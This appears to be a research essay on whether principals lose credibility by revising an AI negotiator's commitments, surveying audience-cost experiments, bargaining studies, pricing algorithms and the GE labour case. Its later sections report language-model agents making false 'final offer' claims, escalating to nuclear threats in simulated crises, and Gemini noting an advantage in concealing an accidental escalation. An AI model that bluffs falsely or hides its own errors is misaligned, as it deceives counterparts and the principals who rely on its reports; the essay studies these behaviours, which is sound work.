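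Leaders lost approval for an empty threat in all seven countries. The supplement to *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* gives an average loss of 0.66 points on a seven-point scale, about half the 1.36 points in the original American experiment, where the comparison involved only 451 people. The loss ranged from 0.29 in India to 0.91 in Germany, and was 0.64 in the United States. Belligerence costs, the approval leaders lose for threatening force in the first place, were less consistent across countries, even in direction.

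In 2006, Tomz and three students also asked 47 British MPs how they expected most voters to react to a similar scenario. Of the MPs who read about an empty threat, 59% expected a majority of voters to disapprove, compared with 15% of those who read that the prime minister stayed out. With so few MPs, the true gap could be anywhere from 19 to 66 points, but even the low end suggests that politicians take the risk of voters disapproving of empty threats seriously.

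The MPs may worry too much about public disapproval of backing down. In Tomz's American experiment, 49% disapproved of the empty threat, just short of the majority that most of the MPs expected. This is only a hint, because the two groups came from different countries and answered different questions. But it fits the historical record, where evidence that leaders feared backing down is easier to find than evidence that it harmed them.

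### New information as an excuse

A president who has made a threat can carry it out or drop it, but can no longer choose to have stayed out from the start. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, 53% approved of a president who carried out the threat and 29% approved of one who dropped it without explanation. When the president cited new information, approval for dropping it rose to 65%, higher than approval for carrying it out.

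The design came from a 2012 experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz. Horowitz later studied automated nuclear threats. Levy and colleagues report that 39% of respondents in the 2012 experiment approved of a president who backed down after receiving new information, compared with 33% for one who had never become involved. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that the new information removed the penalty for backing down than that it made the president more popular than staying out would have.

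Levy and colleagues' experiment used a strong excuse. Participants read that new information showed intervention was not in America's interest, and that military experts agreed. When a follow-up survey tested the two parts separately, each reduced the penalty, though the new intelligence had a slightly larger effect than the experts' agreement. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, found that presidents could also reduce the penalty simply by saying that backing down was in America's interest.

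The 22-point penalty applies to a president who goes back on their word without explaining why. Outside an experiment, a leader who backs down will usually offer a reason, which may partly explain why Snyder and Borghard found so few leaders whose publics had punished them for empty threats.

In a real dispute, people may also doubt the excuse for backing down. The participants learned as a fact that the president had new information, whereas real voters would hear the opposition say it was made up. A company that corrects its AI negotiator could say it had found a fault, and might even be able to show its shareholders the error, but the port would have a harder time checking the claim.

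A rival may also draw a different lesson from the same excuse. Suppose the shipping line explains that it raised its limit to $46 because waiting cost more than it had expected. Shareholders would probably think this sensible. Other ports could believe the explanation and conclude that they can get $46 by keeping ships waiting. A software fault would be a better excuse in this respect, since it reveals nothing about how much delay the line can stand.

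In the experiments on new information, no rival was asked what it would do next. Levy and colleagues came closest by asking Americans whether other countries would believe the president in future. Concern about the president's future credibility helped explain why respondents punished inconsistency, but their answers were still guesses about what foreigners would think.

### Vague threats cost less to abandon

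The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2000 that even a vague nuclear threat can create a "commitment trap". A president who hints at nuclear weapons to deter a chemical attack might feel obliged to use them if the attack came, fearing political punishment for backing down. Schwartz and Horowitz report in *Out of the Loop* that Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondřej Rosendorf tested this on the American public and found a penalty for backing down only when the threat had been explicit.

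In one survey experiment, 1,001 participants read about a hypothetical North Korean chemical attack on the Japanese island of Okinawa that killed 650 American troops and 1,400 Japanese civilians. In different versions, the president had made no threat before the attack, had said that "all military options" were open, or had explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons. When the president then responded with conventional weapons, approval was about the same after the vague threat as after no threat, but significantly lower after the explicit threat. People didn't hold the president to the vague threat even though they had noticed the hint. In a follow-up, they thought nuclear use was about as likely after the vague threat as after the explicit one.

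Using nuclear weapons after the vague threat lowered the president's approval more than holding back did. A president who felt forced by the threat to use them would therefore have misjudged public opinion.

Vague threats are less damaging to abandon, but they also seem to achieve less. In the first British study, everyone first read a version in which Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or aircraft but didn't mention nuclear weapons. At that point, 35% thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO went ahead, and 54% supported going ahead. After an explicit nuclear threat, 56% thought Russia would probably use one, and 45% supported going ahead. Some of the change could come from reading about the crisis twice. The Schwartz and Horowitz study of MPs found smaller changes in the same direction.

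The shipping line would face the same trade-off if it kept its agent's $40 limit vague.

### The missing experiment

In none of these experiments does a state or firm reprogram its own machine during a crisis. In Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario, Russia turns the system on and leaves it on. Schwartz and Horowitz propose further research on whether people would believe that a state had activated such a system, and on automated threats outside a crisis, but not on the effects of changing the system partway through. The experiments on leaders who back down involve human leaders, and the people judging them are mostly their own citizens.

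Renshon and colleagues asked people to predict whether another country would stand firm, but their experiments changed the country's leader, not an agent's instructions.

An experiment could fill this gap with the port dispute. Participants would play the managers of a port that is about to negotiate with the shipping line. They would all learn that the line had recently refused to pay another port more than $40 a container and that those talks had stalled. The researchers would then vary two details at random:

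- **Who was bargaining for the line:** an AI system or a human employee.
- **What the line did next:** it kept the $40 limit until the talks ended without a deal, it changed its negotiator's instructions and paid $46 without explanation, or it did the same and said that the $40 limit had been a mistake.

This gives six groups. Each participant would estimate the chance that the line would hold firm next time and then choose a fee to demand. Other participants would play the line, and everyone would earn money according to the deal they reached, which would give them a reason to choose carefully.

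Comparing what ports demand after the shipping line keeps its limit with what they demand after it changes the limit would measure the credibility cost. If ports demanded an average of $43 a container after seeing the line hold firm and $45 after seeing it rewrite its AI agent's instructions, the revision would have raised their demands by $2. The line would lose up to $2 a container at each port that heard about the revision, depending on how the talks went.

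Comparing the AI and human groups would show whether rivals treat the software differently. They might dismiss a change of instructions as routine maintenance, or they might judge the line more harshly because it had seemed to hand the decision to a machine and then took it back. The groups that heard about a mistake would show whether an excuse that satisfies a leader's own public also satisfies a rival.

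The experiment would need about 390 people in each group, or some 2,300 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups in the share who expect the line to give way. That total is close to the size of Levy and colleagues' sample. The experiment would need about twice as many people to detect a 10-point difference between AI and human negotiators in the penalty for a revision, because that comparison involves four groups.

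The choice of participants would also matter. The British public found an automated threat more believable but the MPs did not, so results from ordinary adults might not hold for experienced negotiators. A smaller study of professional freight negotiators would be a useful check, even if it could detect only large effects.

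## Bargaining experiments with human delegates, programmed agents and language models

In a bargaining experiment, people divide real money and earn less if they hold out too long, whereas people who answer a survey about a crisis risk nothing by recommending a hard line.

Many of these experiments build on the ultimatum game. One person, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and another, the responder, accepts or refuses. In the simplest version, a refusal leaves both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept almost any offer, so in theory the proposer takes nearly everything. Chlaß and Miettinen note that in practice proposers offer 40% to 50% of the sum on average, and responders are very likely to refuse offers of 20% or less.

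### People who use delegates or bind themselves

Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy added delegates to this game in a 2001 experiment. When the other side could see what a delegate stood to earn, delegation helped whichever side used it, proposer or responder, as Schelling predicted. Delegation also affected the outcome when the other side couldn't see the delegate's contract, which theory gave no reason to expect. The presence of a third person may have made the game feel more competitive. The two sides moved in turn, so they could not reach an impasse by both binding themselves at once.

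Delegates may also make agreement harder. Schotter et al. (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, noted that people who bargain face to face in the laboratory nearly always reach efficient deals, while real-world talks often break down. They attributed this to real talks usually taking place between agents rather than principals. If they are right, a firm that hands its bargaining to an AI negotiator might see more standoffs even if nobody intends to be tough. But a human agent can have private reasons to hold out, such as a bonus, which software has only if somebody supplies them.

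Chlaß and Miettinen tested commitment without delegates. They had 288 students in Jena, Germany, divide €12 in each of 16 rounds, with a new partner every time. If they reached no deal, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. Some students played the ordinary ultimatum game. In another version, the responder could first commit to refusing anything below a chosen amount, and the proposer saw that amount before making an offer. In a third, both sides could commit at the same time. The computer enforced every commitment, and nobody could withdraw one.

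In theory, a responder with this power should demand €10, because the proposer would then do no worse by agreeing than by walking away. No responder did, and most asked for about half. They still earned €1.24 more per round, on average, than responders who couldn't commit.

Binding commitments also made impasse rarer, contrary to what Schelling's warning about rival commitments might suggest. By the last rounds, agreement was about 21 percentage points more likely when only the responder could commit than in the ordinary game, and about 26 points more likely when both players could. When both could commit, nearly everyone ended up asking for €5 or €6, so their demands almost never clashed.

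A principal whose agent takes a position near the middle will rarely need to correct it. But the students could find the middle easily, since everyone knew there was €12 to divide. The shipping line and the port each know only their own limits, so neither can be sure what an even split would be. The experiment also can't show how damaging a retreat would be, because nobody could retreat.

### How much room people leave themselves to retreat

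The experiment in *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility* is closer to the case of an AI negotiator, because its participants could back down. The responder announced the smallest offer she would accept and chose how much she would pay if she later accepted less. The proposer saw both numbers before making an offer.

Like the forfeit on the house buyer's bet, this cost binds her only if it is large enough. If her minimum is $6 and the cost is $2, she can still accept $5 and keep $3. If the cost is $6, she loses money by accepting any offer below her minimum. The cost has the same function as *k* in the bargaining models, except that it is a fixed sum chosen by the responder herself.

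Fewer than 40% of responders set the cost of backing out high enough to make their commitment fully credible, even though proposers gave in more often and offered more to those who did. Most responders therefore passed up a better deal and kept the option of backing out. If managers behave similarly, many AI negotiators will have limits that their principals can afford to drop.

In some versions, responders learned whether the proposer had also committed. Chlaß and Miettinen report that this information didn't change how the responders committed, so caution about impasse doesn't fully explain their behavior. A principal might likewise lock its agent into a position without much thought about whether the rival has done the same.

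In *Bargaining under a deadline*, Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003) studied a "reverse" ultimatum game, in which a proposer whose offer is refused can make a better one. The game ends when the responder accepts or the proposer declines to improve the offer. In theory, the proposer ends up with the smallest possible share, because the responder can keep refusing and the proposer would always rather add a little more than lose the deal. A principal with complete freedom to revise would be in the same position, for example a shipping line that rewrote its agent's limit after every refusal. But the participants did not behave as the theory predicts, so being known to be able to revise is probably less damaging than it implies.

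People also draw conclusions from a rival's decision not to commit. For *Information-Signaling in Pre-Trial Bargaining* (2025), Guerra, Lavie and Turrini recruited 2,041 people in Britain to play out a dispute over a defective phone. The seller knew whether the defect was worth 50 or 150 points, but the buyer knew only that 150 was twice as likely as 50. The seller made one settlement offer. If the buyer refused it, they went to trial, which cost each of them 30 points, and the seller paid the buyer for the defect.

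In some groups, the seller could attach a penalty to the offer. If the buyer refused the offer, the seller would pay the value of the defect a second time, to a research fund. The penalty adds 50 points to the cost of a trial for a seller with a strong case and 150 for a seller with a weak one, so the first has more reason to risk it. A buyer who knows only the original odds expects about 87 points from a trial, but one who is convinced that the seller's case is strong expects only 20.

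The penalties largely worked as intended. Sellers with strong cases used them more often and settled for less, and fewer disputes went to trial. But the option also hurt some sellers who didn't use it, because buyers who knew a seller could have attached a penalty sometimes refused generous offers that came without one.

This could matter if AI systems become able to prove that their instructions are locked, as in DiGiovanni's model. At present, a port learns little from a shipping line's ability to edit its agent's limit, since every line can do so. Once locks are available, a line that chooses not to use one might seem to doubt its position before it has changed anything. Principals would then feel some pressure to give up the power to correct mistakes.

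Without such proof, a principal can lie about how much control it has. In *Lying about Delegation* (2015), proposers could hand the decision to a third person, or make it themselves and use that person as a scapegoat. Responders couldn't check who had decided. A significant number of proposers made the decision themselves and said they had delegated it. A port has the same reason to doubt a shipping line that says "the software sets the limit and we can't touch it."

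### Programming an agent before play begins

Setting an agent's behaviour in advance can change what people choose, even when no rival is watching. Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch reported in 2019 that people programmed autonomous vehicles to act more cooperatively than they did when they were driving. Participants had to weigh their own comfort against the good of the group. The researchers suggested that the immediate selfish reward stood out less to someone writing a rule for later.

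Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues found a similar effect in a collective-risk game. Members of a group pay into a common fund, and if the fund falls short of its target, they risk losing what they kept. Groups did better when their members delegated play to artificial agents. The researchers suggested that the agents served as commitment devices. Someone who has delegated can't give in to the temptation to pay less, or cut her payments in anger when another member lets her down.

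Economists call this a behavioural commitment. Schelling's house buyer limits his own options to get a better price from the seller, whereas these participants gained because the agent protected them from their own second thoughts. A firm might leave its AI negotiator's commitments in place for the same reason. Its managers may know that they tend to panic a few days into a standoff, and prefer the limit they set when they were calm. They would then have a reason not to revise it even if no rival ever found out about a revision.

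If this explanation is right, letting people reprogram their agents between rounds should remove part of the benefit. A group member who felt cheated in one round could tell her agent to pay less in the next. De Melo and colleagues found that past experience influenced how people programmed their vehicles, so people would probably use the chance to react to what others had done. But they could also use it to fix a badly chosen program.

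A fixed program can also help the people who deal with it keep cooperating. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, describe research on repeated games in which players who always cooperated helped sustain cooperation among more selfish ones. They consider it an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative over the long run, and they call for experiments in which people and AI agents interact repeatedly.

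People may also resent a machine's demands less than a person's. Participants in Guerra and colleagues' experiment knew their opponents were programs. Buyers were surprisingly willing to accept offers that left them no better off than a trial would, which people rarely do when another person makes the offer. By contrast, Chlaß and Miettinen think their students made modest demands partly because people punish someone who restricts their options. If an AI negotiator provokes less of this resentment, its principal can risk a tougher opening demand. If two firms both reasoned this way, their demands would clash more often.

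### How quickly a language model's stance can change

Researchers can change how a language model bargains by adding a few lines to its instructions. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra haggle over a single item. Telling an agent that it was busy and wanted to close quickly, even at a slightly worse price, changed the prices the two agreed on. In early trials the agents also tended to compromise on their price limits. After the researchers added repeated instructions that the limit was absolute, the same model almost always kept to it.

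Newer models respond to instructions as well. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who privately knew the demand for a product bargained with a seller over the quantity and the payment for up to ten rounds. Liang and Xu told each agent both sides' patience, a number that set how much value a deal lost with each round of delay. With a patience of 0.9, a deal lost 10% of its value each round, and with a patience of 0.4 it lost 60%.

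These numbers accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the design could explain. They also don't have to match the firm's real situation. A round between two AI agents takes seconds, while what the firm actually loses by waiting depends on things like storage bills and approval meetings. A shipping line with ships waiting offshore could tell its agent to bargain as though it could wait all year, then change that instruction an hour later.

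But the port would have to believe it. In most of the negotiations, each agent was simply told how patient the other was. A real port wouldn't see the number in the line's brief, and would suspect the line of exaggerating if the line announced it. The 90% figure therefore applies to a stance that the other side already believes, and is little evidence of how a rival would respond after watching the stance change.

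Replacing the model also changes the outcome. When each model bargained against a copy of itself, the buyer's share averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen. When top models from different companies swapped the roles of buyer and seller, the split moved by 7 to 18 percentage points. On the $30 a container in the port dispute, that would be roughly $2 to $5. With differences this large, a port that deals with the same line every month could notice an unannounced change of model supplier.

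The same negotiations give principals a good reason to keep the power to step in. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time, despite instructions to refuse such deals, while the strongest never did. But impasse was rare, with agents agreeing in 98.9% of negotiations, usually after about three rounds. Neither side had a commitment to defend, and a failure to agree paid nothing, so the study provides little evidence about agents that are stuck.

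Training can produce an impasse and then remove it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a mid-sized Qwen model to buy products from another copy of the model. Reinforcement learning is retraining by reward, and here the reward was

*R* = (*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|,

where *B* is the buyer's budget, *P* the agreed price and *C* the seller's cost. If the budget is $50 and the cost $30, a price of $35 earns 0.75. Walking away, or running out of turns, earns 0. The buyer's behaviour went through four stages:

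| Training steps | Opening offers | Deals |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | Fall sharply from near the full budget | The buyer gets better prices |
| 12–20 | Reach a low point | Talks drag on and agreement is at its rarest |
| 20–30 | Rise slightly and level off | Agreement recovers |
| 30–60 | Fall again | About 90% of possible deals succeed |

Between training steps 12 and 20, the buyer negotiated stubbornly, in a way a principal might want to correct. Training corrected this within about ten steps, because a failed negotiation earned a reward of 0 and a moderate deal earned more. By the end, the buyer captured 84% of the available savings on its deals, up from 24% before training. It also reached agreement more often than before and did better than much larger models.

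The buyer lost little by softening after its stubborn phase because each negotiation started afresh and the sellers kept no record of earlier ones. If they had, and had asked for more from a buyer that had recently given way, softening would have earned a smaller reward, and the deadlock might have lasted longer.

The trained buyer also learned to make false commitments. In one example, it had a budget of $56 for a beauty product, opened at $10 and gradually raised its offer to $30. It then told the seller that it could go no higher, and the seller agreed. This works on a seller who will never deal with the buyer again. A firm that used such an agent every week with the same supplier would teach the supplier to ignore its final offers. The firm might then have to retrain the agent to make its commitments credible.

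A single line in a prompt can also make a seller stubborn. When Liu and colleagues told the seller to refuse nearly all offers, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, as a buyer, captured under 2% of the available savings on the deals it made, and the trained buyer captured 13%. Neither buyer was told that the seller's firmness came from a line of text that somebody could delete.

### Nuclear crises between language models

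In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. All three models have since been superseded.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move and announced its intended action. Both models then acted at the same time, and neither had to do what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender through diplomatic protest and conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack.

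The set-up made it easy to track a rival's reliability. Each model received a record of what its rival had announced and done over the last five turns, with a note of whether the two matched. Serious betrayals stayed on the record longer and faded gradually. Each model then rated whether the rival's announcements matched its actions and whether it followed through on its conditional threats.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
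|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that matched the announcement | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Rival rated its announcements highly credible | 51% | 52% | 21% |
| Rival rated its announcements not credible | 8% | 9% | 21% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest action the models took was to return their forces to where they had been before the crisis, which they did 45 times, or on 6.9% of occasions. They did sometimes reduce the level of violence, de-escalating 25% of the time after a rival's nuclear threat or strike.

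The rules may explain much of the models' behavior, so this may be weaker evidence that AI negotiators refuse to back down than it seems. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The two sides could not end a game by settling, so a concession would normally just lose ground. In one scenario, the models were also told that backing down would be "interpreted as strategic weakness", and in two others that it would set off challenges around the world.

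Claude wrote during one game that if it backed down, every rival worldwide would see that pressure could defeat its resolve. This is the credibility argument almost word for word, but it is also very close to the scenario text Claude had just been given. To explain the lack of concessions, Payne suggests that training may make it harder for models to give in than to escalate, or that the models may treat any concession as a disaster for their reputation. Running the game with neutral briefs and a possible settlement would help to separate these explanations from the effect of the rules.

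A model's stance could also change sharply without anyone revising the model. In games with no deadline, GPT-5.2's most escalatory action was typically a nuclear posture short of any use. With a deadline, it typically escalated at least to threatening the rival's cities. A rival that saw such a shift in a real dispute might conclude that the principal had rewritten the agent's instructions, even though the agent was only responding to the deadline.

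### When the other side changes its position

In some of their private notes, the models treated a rival's retreat as weakness. In one game, Claude wrote that GPT-5.2's credibility was "shattered" because it had twice bluffed about nuclear weapons and had repeatedly done less than it announced. In another, Claude was close to winning with one turn left before the deadline. It noted that GPT-5.2 had failed to carry out a recent nuclear threat and inferred that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won the game.

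The inference was natural but, in that game, badly wrong. Gemini made a similar mistake against GPT-5.2 in a different scenario. Based on a pattern of threats without action, it predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear one. A principal that worries about looking weak after a revision should also consider that a rival who underestimates it may take more risks, which could leave both worse off.

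These notes are suggestive, but Payne asked the models to judge their rival's credibility on every turn and showed them a record of its broken announcements, which would probably elicit comments about credibility anyway. He also didn't vary the rival's retreats at random, so we can't compare how a model treats an opponent that backed down with how it treats an otherwise identical one that didn't.

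Accidents are the closest parallel in these games to a faulty AI negotiator. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. Only the affected model was told that this was unintended, though it could say so publicly. Some models identified an advantage in not disclosing the accident. After one accident, Gemini wrote that its rival now probably thought it was more reckless than it was, and that it would use this impression to secure its gains. A principal might leave a bad stance uncorrected for the same reason, because the rival has mistaken the error for toughness and a correction would remove that advantage.

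Accidents could also have the opposite effect. After one of its own accidents, Claude expressed concern that it had revealed how reluctant it was to escalate on purpose. These are single remarks from a large body of text, and they don't show how often a model would hide a mistake.

None of these studies has a principal that rewrites, retrains or replaces its agent during a dispute while the rival watches. Liang and Xu set each agent's patience before the talks began. Liu and colleagues retrained their buyer only between negotiations. In Payne's games the model played the national leader, and nobody above it could step in.

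These experiments also leave out most of what a principal would fear, the loss *L* in later dealings with others who hear about the revision. Chlaß and Miettinen's students never met the same partner twice, and participants in Guerra and colleagues' experiment knew that the programs had no memory. Payne's models remembered a rival's conduct within a game, but nothing carried over to the next one. The stakes were also small. The students in Jena typically earned €11, and the models had nothing of their own to lose. An experiment in which *L* is close to zero will understate what a shipping line with two hundred ports could lose by revising a commitment.

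Researchers could run the port dispute experiment fairly cheaply with language models, because they can copy a game and replay it. They could stop one of Payne's games at the tenth turn and vary only whether the rival's government announces that it has left its AI system unchanged, given it more flexible instructions or corrected a fault in it. A new opponent could then read the record and start its own dispute with the same government. This would show whether models demand more from a principal that has revised its agent.

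## What firms and governments do with automated systems that bargain, price or threaten

A large employer that bargains with the same unions every few years has far more at stake than a student in a bargaining experiment. In 1960 one such employer refused to change its offer, partly because of how the change would look.

### General Electric's single offer

The employer was General Electric (GE), and its negotiators were human. We know a good deal about its reasoning because the dispute reached a federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, in *National Labor Relations Board v. General Electric Company* (1969).

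A strike in 1946 forced GE into a settlement that it later called a "debacle". Lemuel Boulware, one of its vice presidents, then urged a new approach, which became known as Boulwarism. GE asked its local managers what workers wanted, worked out what it could afford and turned the results into one complete offer. It then marketed the offer to its employees much as it marketed its products, with a huge publicity campaign. GE would change the offer if the union pointed out facts GE had overlooked, but not merely because the union disagreed.

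GE believed that ordinary haggling hurt its credibility with its employees. It thought that if it opened low and then raised its offer, the union would get the credit for money GE had been willing to pay all along.

In 1960 GE was bargaining with a union that represented about 70,000 of its workers. When GE revealed its offer on 29 August, the union's negotiators asked it to delay the publicity so that GE's position wouldn't become fixed before they could suggest changes. GE held back most of the publicity for one day.

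A month later, with a strike close, the union suggested moving some of the money on offer into unemployment benefits. This would clearly add nothing to GE's costs. Philip Moore, GE's chief negotiator, replied that GE had told employees the offer was final and "we would look ridiculous to change it at this late date". A colleague later gave three reasons for refusing, two of which were that GE would look foolish.

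The strike began on 2 October. GE had earlier refused to drop a retraining plan from its offer. On 21 October, when the union was plainly about to give in, GE agreed to let local branches decide about retraining, since a concession was by then unlikely to encourage the union to hold out. The union gave in the next day.

This is good evidence for the last step of the credibility argument. GE could have changed its offer at any time, the change looked cheap, and its negotiators said they refused partly because they feared looking weak. But the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that brought the case, found that GE also wanted to show its workers that the union was useless, which a fixed offer helped to do. It's also hard to call the refusal a mistake from GE's point of view, since GE got its terms after three weeks.

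### What the court forbade

American law requires employers to bargain with unions in good faith. Two of the three judges agreed with the Board that GE's overall conduct had broken this duty. Judge Irving Kaufman wrote that the company was "trapped by its own creation". It had told everyone that pressure would never move it, so it couldn't accept even a harmless compromise without seeming to lose.

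The Second Circuit held that an employer may not make take-it-or-leave-it offers while publicizing its firmness so heavily that it can no longer change its position. An employer may still open with its best offer, tell its workers about it and refuse to improve it.

Judge Waterman, who agreed with Kaufman, wrote that a company may advertise that its offer is fair and that it currently sees no reason to change it, but shouldn't advertise a policy of never changing an offer under union pressure. He reasoned that if it did, its pride and its reputation for truthfulness would keep it from changing the offer even if it later wanted to.

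Judge Friendly dissented on this point. He agreed that GE had broken the law by withholding cost information and by going behind the national negotiators to deal with local branches. But GE had reached an agreement with the union, nobody had challenged the fairness of its offer, and Congress had said that the duty to bargain doesn't require anyone to make a concession. He thought the majority had let the Board police bargaining styles.

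Kaufman wrote that an employer who tells his negotiator not to budge and then leaves on a long vacation is no different from one who stays and gives the same order every day. By that reasoning, an American employer couldn't avoid the duty by locking its AI negotiator at a fixed wage and announcing that nobody could change it. But the duty comes from labour law, so the shipping line and the port would be free to use this tactic against each other.

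### Pricing rules that rivals learn to expect

Economists know more about software that sets prices than about software that negotiates. A pricing algorithm can respond to what rivals charge without making them an offer, and rivals who understand the response may change their own prices because of it. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, found that some online retailers could change prices more often than others and reacted automatically when rivals changed theirs.

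A pricing algorithm works as a commitment because firms replace it much less often than it changes the price. In the model in *Pricing with algorithms* (2022), the commitment lasts until the seller updates the algorithm. If prices change much more often than sellers update their algorithms, the sellers in the model inevitably end up colluding.

*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) examines a firm that both reacts faster than its rival and sticks to its pricing rule over many periods. This can be illustrated with invented numbers. Two shops sell similar phone cases, which cost them nothing to supply. The number of cases a shop sells each week, in thousands, is 12 − 2 × (its own price) + (the other shop's price).

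If both shops set their prices at the same moment, each charges $4. Suppose the first shop instead adopts an algorithm that reacts instantly to the second shop's price. The algorithm charges $5.50 if the second shop charges $6, and otherwise picks whatever price earns the first shop the most that week.

| | First shop's price | Second shop's price | First shop earns | Second shop earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
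| Both set prices at once | $4.00 | $4.00 | $32,000 | $32,000 |
| Second shop goes along with the rule | $5.50 | $6.00 | $38,500 | $33,000 |
| Second shop takes its best alternative | $4.07 | $4.29 | $33,150 | $32,140 |
| Second shop charges $6, then the first shop's manager overrides the rule | $4.50 | $6.00 | $40,500 | $27,000 |

The second shop earns slightly more by charging $6, so it does. The first shop then earns more than the $36,000 a week it would get if the two colluded and both charged $6. In Brown and MacKay's model, too, the firm with the algorithm can earn more than its share of what collusion would bring.

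As the last row shows, once the second shop has posted its price of $6, the first shop's manager can earn an extra $2,000 that week by overriding the algorithm and charging $4.50. The second shop can anticipate this, so with these numbers it will charge $6 only if it thinks the chance of an override is below about 14%.

The manager also has a reason not to override the algorithm. If an override destroyed the second shop's trust in the rule, the first shop would earn $33,150 in each later week instead of $38,500. That weekly loss of $5,350 is more than twice the $2,000 gain from overriding. A manager who thinks about next week therefore leaves the algorithm alone, as the credibility argument predicts, and customers pay higher prices as a result.

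Few economists have modelled a manager who can override the firm's pricing algorithm. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) names a 2024 model by Matthew Leisten as one of the exceptions. If managers can override an algorithm freely and without blame, its rule binds the firm no more than the shipping line's easily edited $40 limit does.

### How often managers override a pricing algorithm

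Brown and MacKay write that firms update their pricing software and rules infrequently, and they cite work by Leon Musolff showing that independent sellers on Amazon stick to their rules to some degree. Companies that sell pricing algorithms advertise that a client can "set it and forget it". They also promote the algorithms as protection against rash decisions, which is closer to restraining a manager's own impatience than to threatening a rival.

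At the online fashion retailer Zalando, an algorithm sets discounts, and managers who specialise in a type of clothing can replace them with deeper ones. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that these overrides accounted for about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue. Managers usually made them once a week.

Zalando's managers overrode the algorithm when they noticed a fashion trend it had missed or when too much stock was piling up. These reasons had little to do with looking firm. The algorithm also set discounts for shoppers, who don't gain a bargaining advantage from learning that somebody corrected one. Managers evidently override a system routinely when they can do so without losing credibility.

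But the overrides were often mistakes. In an experiment on 32,000 products, Huelden and colleagues blocked some of the overrides forecast to be poor, and profits rose. In a second experiment, on about 650,000 products, they blocked every override. Revenue fell and profits didn't change significantly. A company may therefore leave an AI negotiator's position alone because it has learned that its managers' corrections are unreliable, which outsiders couldn't distinguish from a fear of seeming weak.

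Inertia can also look like a deliberate refusal to revise. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* examines hotels whose managers received advice from a pricing algorithm but set the prices themselves. Changing a price took effort, so managers did it only about once a month, although the advice changed much more often. A hotel that kept an outdated price through a busy week was probably not trying to signal anything.

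People seem to want the power to override, even when using it costs them money. Normann and colleagues had 300 participants run competing firms over five long games. Some could let an algorithm set their prices for a whole game. Others could take its recommendations and override them in any round. More people chose to use the algorithm when they could override it.

The algorithm in this experiment tried to keep prices at 4, the price at which the two firms together earned the most. If a rival undercut it, the algorithm charged 1 in the next round as a punishment and returned to 4 once the rival had also charged 1. When both firms charged 4, each earned 120 points per round. A firm that undercut at 3 earned 180 in that round and 30 in the next, for a total of 210 instead of 240.

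Many participants undercut anyway, or overrode their own algorithm. By the last game, prices were lower in both groups with an algorithm than in a third group that had none. One of those two groups couldn't override its algorithm, so overriding can't fully explain the lower prices. But the participants who could override gave up a valuable commitment for a quick gain, unlike the patient manager in the phone case example. A rival would therefore have been unwise to assume that a firm would leave its algorithm alone just because doing so was more profitable in the long run.

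### AI systems that negotiate with suppliers

Companies have begun to use AI negotiators for purchasing. Liang and Xu report that Walmart uses agents made by Pactum for small, routine contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that Boeing, BP and other large buyers use comparable products. Their source for both claims is the vendors' websites, which are reasonable evidence of who the customers are but not of how the negotiations go.

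The buyer sets the agent's limits and can write them into its brief, which Liang and Xu describe as the agent's mandate. Commercial systems add other controls, including databases for checking costs, rules about which deals need approval, and people who sign off on the result. If a manager has to sign, the manager can reopen the agent's final offer, so a supplier who knows this has good reason to ask for the manager.

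A buyer also has ordinary reasons to change its limits, such as a new budget or a jump in the price of steel, and it doesn't have to tell its suppliers. How often buyers do this in the middle of a negotiation is private commercial information.

People who design tests for AI negotiators treat such changes as normal. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) built a test in which an agent handles refunds, bills or sales for a simulated person. In 30% of the situations, that person tightens the agent's limit at the third turn. An agent selling a bicycle might hear that it must now get at least $425 instead of $400. If it then accepts $410, it has broken its instructions.

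The test can't show how a revision affects credibility, because the other side follows a fixed script and never penalizes the agent for changing its limit. The revision also makes the seller tougher, which is easier than softening because it doesn't look weak. A principal stuck in an impasse usually needs to soften.

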